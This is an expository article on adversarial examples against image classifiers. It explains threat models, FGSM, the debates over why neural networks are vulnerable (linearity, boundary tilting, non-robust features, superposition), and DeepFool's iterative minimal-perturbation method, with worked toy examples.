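# Adversarial Examples for Neural Networks: FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and the Obfuscated-Gradients Critique of Defences

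## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. The model classifies the original correctly, and the changed version usually looks the same to a person. Early research concerned spam and malware filters, but since 2013 most of it has concerned image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter use a photograph of a pig, which a network labels "pig" with 91% probability. They compute a pattern of noise to mislead the network, multiply it by 0.005 and add it to the photograph. The same network labels the result "airliner" with 99% probability.

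*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives several reasons to study adversarial examples. One is security, since a malware author gains directly when a filter passes a malicious file. Attacks also help find rare failures, even in systems that nobody intends to harm. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, while a deliberate search may find one at once.

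Carlini and colleagues observed that other researchers quickly broke most published defences against adversarial examples, and attributed much of this to how hard it is to test a defence correctly. Testing is hard partly because of how a classifier computes its answer.

### From pixels to probabilities, and back again

A digital image is a list of numbers. Most formats store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. Research on adversarial examples often uses three image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels, so each image has 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels with a red, green and blue value per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs,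 normally with 1,000 classes. At the usual 224 × 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 values.

A classifier takes these values, x, and computes one score per class. The scores are the logits, z₁ to z_C, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A final step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how badly the model did on an image whose correct class is y. It is usually cross-entropy, −ln p_y, which here equals 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

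Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower the loss over many labelled images. This requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, which backpropagation computes by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer. At each layer it also computes the derivative with respect to the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before. The first layer's inputs are the pixel values, so backpropagation can also give the input gradient, ∇ₓ loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

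Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two uses side by side:

training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ

attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with θ fixed

Here δ is the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the input.

A toy classifier with four input values computes the score f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (2, −1, 3, −2) and b = −0.5. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. For the input x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.4. The gradient of f with respect to the input is w for every x, so raising the third value by 0.1 always raises the score by 0.3. Adding the perturbation δ = (−0.1, 0, −0.1, 0) changes the score by −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, to −0.1. This changes the predicted class, so x + δ is an adversarial example.

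### How small is a small change?

The size of δ depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, which for this δ is 0.1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the values that changed, which is 2. The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and it is meaningful only if the norm is specified.

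Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm as the most common budget for CIFAR-10. It lets the attacker change each stored value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, raising some and lowering others, as long as each stays between 0 and 255. If every value moves by the full 8 steps, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so the sizes of budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image discards them.

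These norms are a crude measure of what people notice. A slight rotation changes many pixel values by a lot but leaves the picture recognisable, and a malware writer cares only that the altered file still works. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are exactly defined and because a model that fails even under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. However, a model that withstands every change within a norm budget may still fail against rotations, stickers or other changes.

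### The 2013 papers and the attacker's two problems

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. Those filters were linear, like the toy classifier. In 2013, two groups independently showed that gradient-based optimisation produces adversarial examples for neural networks too, though they formulated the attacker's problem differently.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper put online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attack classifiers that give each input a single score, g, which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attack fixes a perturbation budget, d_max, and minimises g(x′) over all x′ within that distance of the original. It takes a small step against the gradient of g, moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region if the step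 went outside, and repeats until g stops falling. It pushes g as low as possible rather than just below zero, because a defender could catch an input that barely crossed the threshold by shifting the threshold slightly.

One demonstration altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7, although the result looked only faintly like a 7. A more practical test used malware in PDF files. The classifiers counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them tends to corrupt the file. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to get malware past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time.

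Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that the model labels x + δ as t, and every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

The condition on the label is awkward, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. Szegedy and colleagues therefore moved it into the quantity to minimise. In the form that Carlini and Wagner give in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the problem becomes:

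minimise c·‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, t), with the same limits on the values

The loss here is computed for the wrong label t, so lowering it moves the input towards t. The constant c sets how heavily the size of δ is penalised. If c is too large, δ stays tiny and the label does not change. If it is too small, the label changes but δ is larger than necessary. The attack solves the problem repeatedly for different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that works. The solver was a version of L-BFGS that keeps each value within upper and lower limits. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients.

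Against AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the perturbations averaged 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps. Even when Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to MNIST digits to make them hard to read, the network still labelled about half of them correctly, while it got none of the adversarial examples right. They also found that an adversarial example made for one network often worked on another with a different architecture or different training images. This property, called transfer, was perhaps their most surprising result, because it means that an attacker can fool a model without having it. L-BFGS was slow, but within about a year Goodfellow and colleagues had a much faster attack that needs a single gradient step.

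The two formulations have remained in use:

- **Smallest perturbation:** minimise ‖δ‖ such that the label of x + δ is wrong.
- **Fixed budget:** maximise loss(x + δ, y) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If attackers could solve both problems exactly, finding the smallest successful perturbation would give more information than solving the fixed-budget problem. An adversarial example exists within ε exactly when the smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε, so knowing its size gives the answer for every budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses this point to recommend smallest-perturbation attacks for plotting accuracy against the whole range of budgets, where standard evaluations report a single ε. Another weakness of the fixed-budget problem is that it uses the loss as a stand-in for the label. A higher loss usually brings a wrong label closer but doesn't guarantee one, and a poorly chosen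 loss can make an attack fail.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A claim that a model is robust is meaningless without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. An attack must also stay within the threat model to count against the defence. If the claim covers ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a perturbation of 2 may be interesting but does not refute it.

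An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular label, such as "airliner" for the image of a pig. Targeted attacks are harder, at least when there are many classes. With only two classes, as in the toy classifier, the two goals are the same. The attacker's capabilities are mostly defined by the norm and the perturbation budget.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and read the outputs, which may be probabilities or only the final label. NIST places gray-box attacks between these two, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

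Attackers with only black-box access can still succeed, largely because adversarial examples made for one model often transfer to another. An attacker can train a substitute model, use its gradients to make adversarial examples, and send these to the target. Biggio and colleagues did this to the PDF classifiers in 2013. With a substitute trained on only 100 files, their attacks worked almost as often as with full knowledge of the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, applied the method to commercial services. After 800 queries to each, a classifier from Amazon misclassified 96.19% of their transferred examples and one from Google misclassified 88.94%.

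The white-box case is the most important test of a defence, because robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, but not the reverse. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the enemy knows the system. The method must be public, but a defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it through queries. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), add that limits on the attacker's computing time are not meaningful. If an attack succeeds equally often on two models but takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other, the model that takes longer to attack is no more robust.

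Full knowledge of a defence helps an attacker little unless the attack uses that knowledge. Existing attacks come with settings that researchers tuned against earlier models, and a new defence may stop them for some incidental reason. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence using full knowledge of it.

### Why a robustness score is only an upper bound

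Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly both in their original form and under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't check every perturbation of 3,072 values, so they run one or more attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly under all of them. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attack might find it, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

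The toy classifier shows how an input can survive a weak attack without being robust. Suppose the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1 and the attack tries only δ = (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The four effects on the score are 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, which cancel, so the score stays at 0.4 and the attack fails. But the perturbation (−0.1, 0, −0.1, 0), which is within the same budget, changes the label.

A low score needs no such caution. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, which no stronger attack could lower. A high score can be misleading, as earlier PDF experiments by Biggio and colleagues showed. Their neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than their support vector machines. The networks ended in a sigmoid, which squeezes the score g into the range from 0 to 1, so by the chain rule the input gradient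 contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor falls from 0.25 at g = 0.5 to about 0.001 at g = 0.999. For most of the malicious files, the gradient was so close to zero that the attack stopped after a few steps, a case of what researchers later called gradient masking. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attack that drew each file towards regions where legitimate files were common, giving it a direction to follow where g was flat. With that term, the attack evaded the same networks far more often.

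## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

The input gradient of an ordinary network is rarely as flat as in those PDF experiments. One step along it is usually enough to change the label, and Goodfellow and colleagues used this fact to build an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They also took its success as evidence for the theory that neural networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Researchers still use the attack, but the theory has held up less well, and no other explanation has settled the question either.

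### Deriving the attack

FGSM solves the fixed-budget problem approximately, for an ℓ∞ budget. Let J(x) be the loss for fixed weights and a fixed correct label, and let g be its input gradient. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to its linear approximation:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ on its own. The best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The size of gᵢ makes no difference. For all values at once, this gives

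δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The linear approximation then rises by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. The attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. If the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is limited to ε instead, the step that most increases the linear approximation is ε·g/‖g‖₂, which follows the gradient itself and changes some pixels more than others.

The toy classifier from the previous section has weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2) and gives its input a score of 0.4. Raising the loss means lowering this score, so FGSM moves each value against the sign of its weight, giving δ = (−ε, ε, −ε, ε). The score falls by ε‖w‖₁ = ε(2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 8ε, and the label flips once ε exceeds 0.05. At ε = 0.06, the score is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, since no other perturbation within the budget lowers the score further, but for a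 neural network it is only as good as the linear approximation.

### Many small changes

The toy classifier has four inputs, but an image has many more. Suppose a linear classifier has n inputs and all its weights have the same magnitude, m. FGSM changes the score by εmn, because the changes to the inputs all move the score in the same direction. Random noise that adds or subtracts ε at each input with equal probability mostly cancels out, so its typical effect (the standard deviation) is only εm√n. The worst case therefore exceeds typical noise by a factor of √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. With unequal weights the factor is somewhat smaller. For the toy classifier, it is 1.89 instead of 2.

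The core of the linear explanation is that changes too small to see at any one pixel can add up to a large change in the score. Adding random noise of the same size does not reveal this effect. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "accidental steganography", in which the classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even if much stronger signals are present in the image.

### What one step achieves

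The attack worked on every kind of model that Goodfellow and colleagues tried, including linear models and maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

| Images | Model | ε | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax classifier without hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
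| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST budget is large, at about 64 of the 255 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. Their preprocessing of the CIFAR-10 images changed the scale of the pixel values, so 0.1 is not comparable with the later standard of 8/255. Their best-known demonstration used a far smaller budget of ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. This was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to a photograph from ImageNet.

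A cheap attack also makes it practical to train on adversarial examples. At each training step, Goodfellow and colleagues computed new FGSM examples against the current weights and minimised an equal mixture of two losses:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ), y)

Training on FGSM examples cut a maxout network's error under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary digits. When the network misclassified an adversarial example, its confidence in the wrong label still averaged 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate applies only to the attack used in training, and networks trained this way usually fail against multi-step attacks.

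Random noise was a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with uniform noise between −ε and ε. Their error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as without noise. The factor of √n may explain this, because random noise almost never points in a direction that does much harm.

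### The case for linearity

The success of FGSM is some evidence for the linear explanation, because an attack derived from a linear approximation ought to fail against a strongly curved function. Goodfellow and colleagues added that the usual components of neural networks are close to linear by design, because this makes training easier. The ReLU, for example, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When they moved a digit further and further in the FGSM direction, the logits changed piecewise linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This counted against an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images.

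The theory also offers an explanation for transfer. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact end point, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, one network's adversarial examples should fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two simpler models on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When a linear softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near a learned centre, the figure was 54.3%. The maxout network therefore seems to share much of its behaviour with a linear classifier, though Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that this did not account for all of the transferred mistakes.

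The RBF network was also less confident when it was wrong. FGSM gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its mean confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, against 60.6% on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the field had made models easier to mislead by designing them to be easy to train. Their explanation later inspired defences such as thermometer encoding, which recodes each pixel as a row of binary digits to break up the linear response.

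### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first objected to the argument from dimension. The effect of the perturbation grows with n, but the score is also a sum of n terms, and if it grows equally fast, the perturbation's effect relative to the score does not increase. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s, once at the usual 28 × 28 pixels and once on digits enlarged to 200 × 200, which have more than 50 times as many dimensions. To make the classifier mislabel 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Per pixel, that is 0.16 in both cases, and the perturbations looked equally strong.

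The result depends on how Tanay and Griffin enlarged the images. Interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so a digit's score grows as fast as the effect of the worst-case perturbation. If the pixel values were unrelated to the weights, their contributions to the score would largely cancel, as random noise does, and the score would grow only with √n. High dimension therefore makes a linear classifier vulnerable to small perturbations to the extent that its inputs are poorly aligned with its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues did not show that natural images are poorly aligned in this way.

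Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels in the right half equally. To change its answer on an image from the black class, an attacker has to turn the right half grey and then nearly white, and by then a person would change their answer too. So a classifier can be linear and have 10,000-dimensional inputs without having adversarial examples.

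Their own account starts from the observation that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Training has to place the boundary between classes correctly where there are images, but does little to constrain it elsewhere. The boundary may therefore tilt until it runs close to the images. To reproduce this in the toy classifier, we can add a fifth input that is 0 in every real image, like a pixel in a black border. Because the input is always 0, giving it a weight of −20 changes no prediction on real images. But an attacker who raises it by ε lowers the score by another 20ε, for a total of 28ε, and the label now flips at about ε = 0.014 instead of 0.05.

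The data can still vary slightly along this direction. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the second axis changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data. Tanay and Griffin also found that regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits this tilting in linear classifiers. They regarded the strongest adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting. Kim, Seo and Jeon extended the idea to deep networks in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) and conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

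Boundary tilting explains how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile, and why the perturbations often look like meaningless noise. It explains transfer less well. If the tilt comes from overfitting, the boundaries of two networks trained on different images should tilt in different directions, yet such networks share many adversarial examples. Penalising the weights has also done little to help deep networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied a weight penalty to the first layer of a maxout network, even a small penalty left it with over 5% error on its training digits, and smaller ones did not help.

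### How straight is the path?

Both sides of that dispute reasoned mainly from linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured how linear real networks are. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and its slope changes where two regions meet. The paper's algorithm finds every point where the straight line between two images crosses from one region to another. If a network were linear around an image, the line from the image to its FGSM version would stay within a single region.

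The lines crossed many regions. In normally trained networks, a line in the FGSM direction typically crossed more regions than an equally long line in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36. The lower quartile was 0.99, so in about a quarter of cases the FGSM line crossed no more regions than the random one. These crossings matter because the slope changed along the way, with gradients differing from the gradient at the starting image by more than 250% on average.

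These measurements refute the literal claim that an image and its FGSM version lie on the same linear piece of the function. They do not rule out a weaker claim, because FGSM only needs the loss to keep rising along one line, and the gradient can change a great deal in directions in which the attack never moves.

Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with the linear explanation. Networks trained to be robust crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change in input, so the more robust networks were also more linear. This makes sense if robustness depends on how steep the function is rather than how straight it is, since a linear function with a gentle slope is robust to small changes.

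Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved a form of the weaker claim for networks whose weights are random. The simplest case has one hidden layer:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x)

Here σ is the activation function, such as the ReLU, m is now the number of hidden units, and the sign of f gives the class. Montanari and Wu scale the weights so that the output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, while an input with n values has length √n. A step of moderate length along the gradient is then enough to change the sign of f. As n grows, the chance of success approaches 100%, and the step becomes vanishingly small relative to the input. Earlier proofs restricted the network's width, but this one holds for any width and extends to networks with several layers. The proof requires f to be nearly linear only along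 the gradient, not in every direction around x.

An older line of theory explains adversarial examples without assuming linearity. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and each class covers a fixed share of it, nearly every input lies close to the boundary between classes. Montanari and Wu point out that this explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why a single gradient step finds them so easily. Their own theorem explains both, but only for untrained networks. It shows that adversarial examples can arise without overfitting or any peculiarity of the training images, but not whether training makes networks more or less vulnerable.

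### Features that people cannot see

The most influential rival to the linear explanation places the cause in the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that the feature tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make the average of y·f(x + δ) negative using perturbations δ within the given budget. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. On this account, adversarial examples are inputs in which an attacker has altered the features that people cannot see.

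Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Store the result with the label "cat", although to a person it still shows a dog.
4. Do the same to the whole training set, and train a new network on it from scratch.
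5. Test the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

To a person, every label in this training set looks wrong. Yet when Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the second network classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful from them. In a harder version, each class was always relabelled as the same other class, so that every dog became a "cat". The visible content then leads the network to wrong answers, because it learns that things that look like dogs are cats, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

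This counts against the view that adversarial examples are only a symptom of overfitting, because the perturbations evidently contain information about real images. It also gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks find the same non-robust features in similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled a normally trained network of that architecture.

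In their second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly robust, even though none of them were adversarial examples.

The online journal *Distill* published a set of responses. The philosophical study *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that groups who began as sceptics ended up replicating and extending the findings. Two responses, however, narrowed the conclusion. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the randomly relabelled images still contained faint traces of visible features, which could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The version with fixed pairs avoids this problem because its visible features point to the wrong class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just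 Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn to classify real images. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults of a single network, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features need not be the only cause.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built sets of images that contain only robust or only non-robust features. They used these sets to train networks without labels, for instance by having a network fill in hidden patches of an image. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could label images using what each network had learned, compared with a network trained on ordinary images. In the worst case among four training methods, the robust features of CIFAR-10 retained 79.1% of the accuracy obtained with ordinary images, and the non-robust features retained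 30.7%. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

That conclusion depends partly on what "real" means. A pattern that predicts the labels of new photographs is real in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues need, even if it isn't useful to a network trained without labels. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust images had little robustness under stronger attacks. This is a more serious objection, because it weakens the experiment with rebuilt images and therefore the claim that vulnerability lies mainly in the data, though it doesn't affect the relabelling experiment.

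### Crowded representations

Non-robust features don't explain why a particular perturbation works on a particular network. Since 2025, two groups have tried to explain this with superposition, an idea from research on the inner workings of networks. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 100 concepts if their directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, where only a few concepts are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Many small changes add up here as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, but inside the network.

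*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studies small models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often led the models to pack more of them into the same units, which is called superposition, and the models generally became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so in these models superposition and vulnerability influence each other.

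Gorton and Lewis's evidence for ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, is indirect because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity down into separate features. These reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, as expected if robust networks had less superposition. Adversarial examples from an iterated attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary images did. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they cannot measure how much it contributes.

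Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more limited claim and test it more closely. They trained small linear networks to report which of k classes had the most evidence in the input, after compressing the input to m dimensions. Because the true class can always be computed, they could count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true one. When m equalled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, but attacks succeeded when m was smaller. The network with m equal to k is a linear model without adversarial examples, like Tanay and Griffin's classifier for black and white half-images, but here adding superposition is enough to create them.

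Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best perturbation from how the class directions overlap. Perturbations found by an iterated attack matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is weaker support than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two logits, so any competent gradient attack should come close to it, with or without superposition.

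They also tested whether attacks transferred between networks trained from different random starting points. When the inputs were statistically independent, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs made all the networks arrange their classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which transfer comes from the shared data, and suggests how the data could produce it.

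The evidence is weaker in larger networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output and tested whether the overlap between classes predicted how an attack on one class would disturb the logits of the others. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but that network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. With ten dimensions, one per class, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional networks, so overlap between classes in the last layer explains little of their vulnerability. Superposition in earlier layers might explain more, but researchers would have to identify the features there to test this. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

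## DeepFool: estimating the smallest perturbation that changes a label

FGSM limits the perturbation to a fixed size. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) returned to the problem of finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It defines the size of that perturbation as the network's robustness at that image and proposes a fast way to estimate it. The L-BFGS attack took seconds per image even on small networks. DeepFool is faster because it treats the network as linear around the current point, and a short formula gives the smallest perturbation for a linear classifier.

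### The distance to a flat boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. For a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, it is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so reaching the boundary requires w·r = −f(x). Any part of r at right angles to w adds length without changing the score, so the shortest r is a multiple of w:

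r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. The toy classifier has w = (2, −1, 3, −2) and a score of 0.4, so ‖w‖₂² = 4 + 1 + 9 + 4 = 18 and the length is 0.4/√18 ≈ 0.094. The perturbation is r ≈ (−0.044, 0.022, −0.067, 0.044), which changes the third value most because that value has the largest weight.

In a general ℓp norm, the distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, because by Hölder's inequality r can change the score by at most ‖w‖_q·‖r‖_p. For ℓ∞, q is 1 and the distance is 0.4/8 = 0.05, the same ε at which FGSM flipped the label. The perturbation is then (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05). Its ℓ2 length is 0.1, slightly more than the minimum of 0.094, but the perturbation that achieves that minimum changes one value by 0.067.

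### Following a curved boundary

The boundary of a neural network is curved, so one step usually misses it. DeepFool computes the gradient at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the function were linear, and repeats until the label changes:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

Take a classifier with two inputs, f(u, v) = u² − v, whose boundary is the parabola v = u². Starting from (1, 0), DeepFool moves as follows:

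| Step | Point | Score f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.16 |
| 2 | (0.521, 0.266) | 0.006 |
| 3 | (0.518, 0.269) | 0.00001 |

The score shrinks this quickly because DeepFool is a form of Newton's method. With a single input, the update is x − f(x)/f′(x), Newton's rule for finding where a function equals zero. With many inputs, the linearised equation has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool chooses the one nearest the current point.

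The final point is 0.552 from the start. The nearest point on the parabola is (0.590, 0.348), at a distance of 0.538, so DeepFool's perturbation is 2.6% too long. Each step is the shortest one from the point reached so far, but their sum need not be the shortest route from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that this greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the minimum, though they believed it came close. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) proved that with two classes the steps converge to the boundary if it is close enough and the gradient is neither too small nor too quick to change. Their proof does not show that the steps reach the nearest part of the boundary.

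In the table, the score approaches zero without becoming negative, so the label has not changed. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end. In the toy classifier, this takes the score from 0 to −0.008.

With more than two classes, DeepFool also has to choose which boundary to aim for. Each iteration has three steps:

1. For every other class k, compute f′ₖ, its logit minus the logit of the original class, and w′ₖ, the same difference between their input gradients.
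2. Estimate the distance to each class as |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖₂ and choose the class with the smallest.
3. Add the perturbation |f′ₖ|·w′ₖ / ‖w′ₖ‖₂² for that class.

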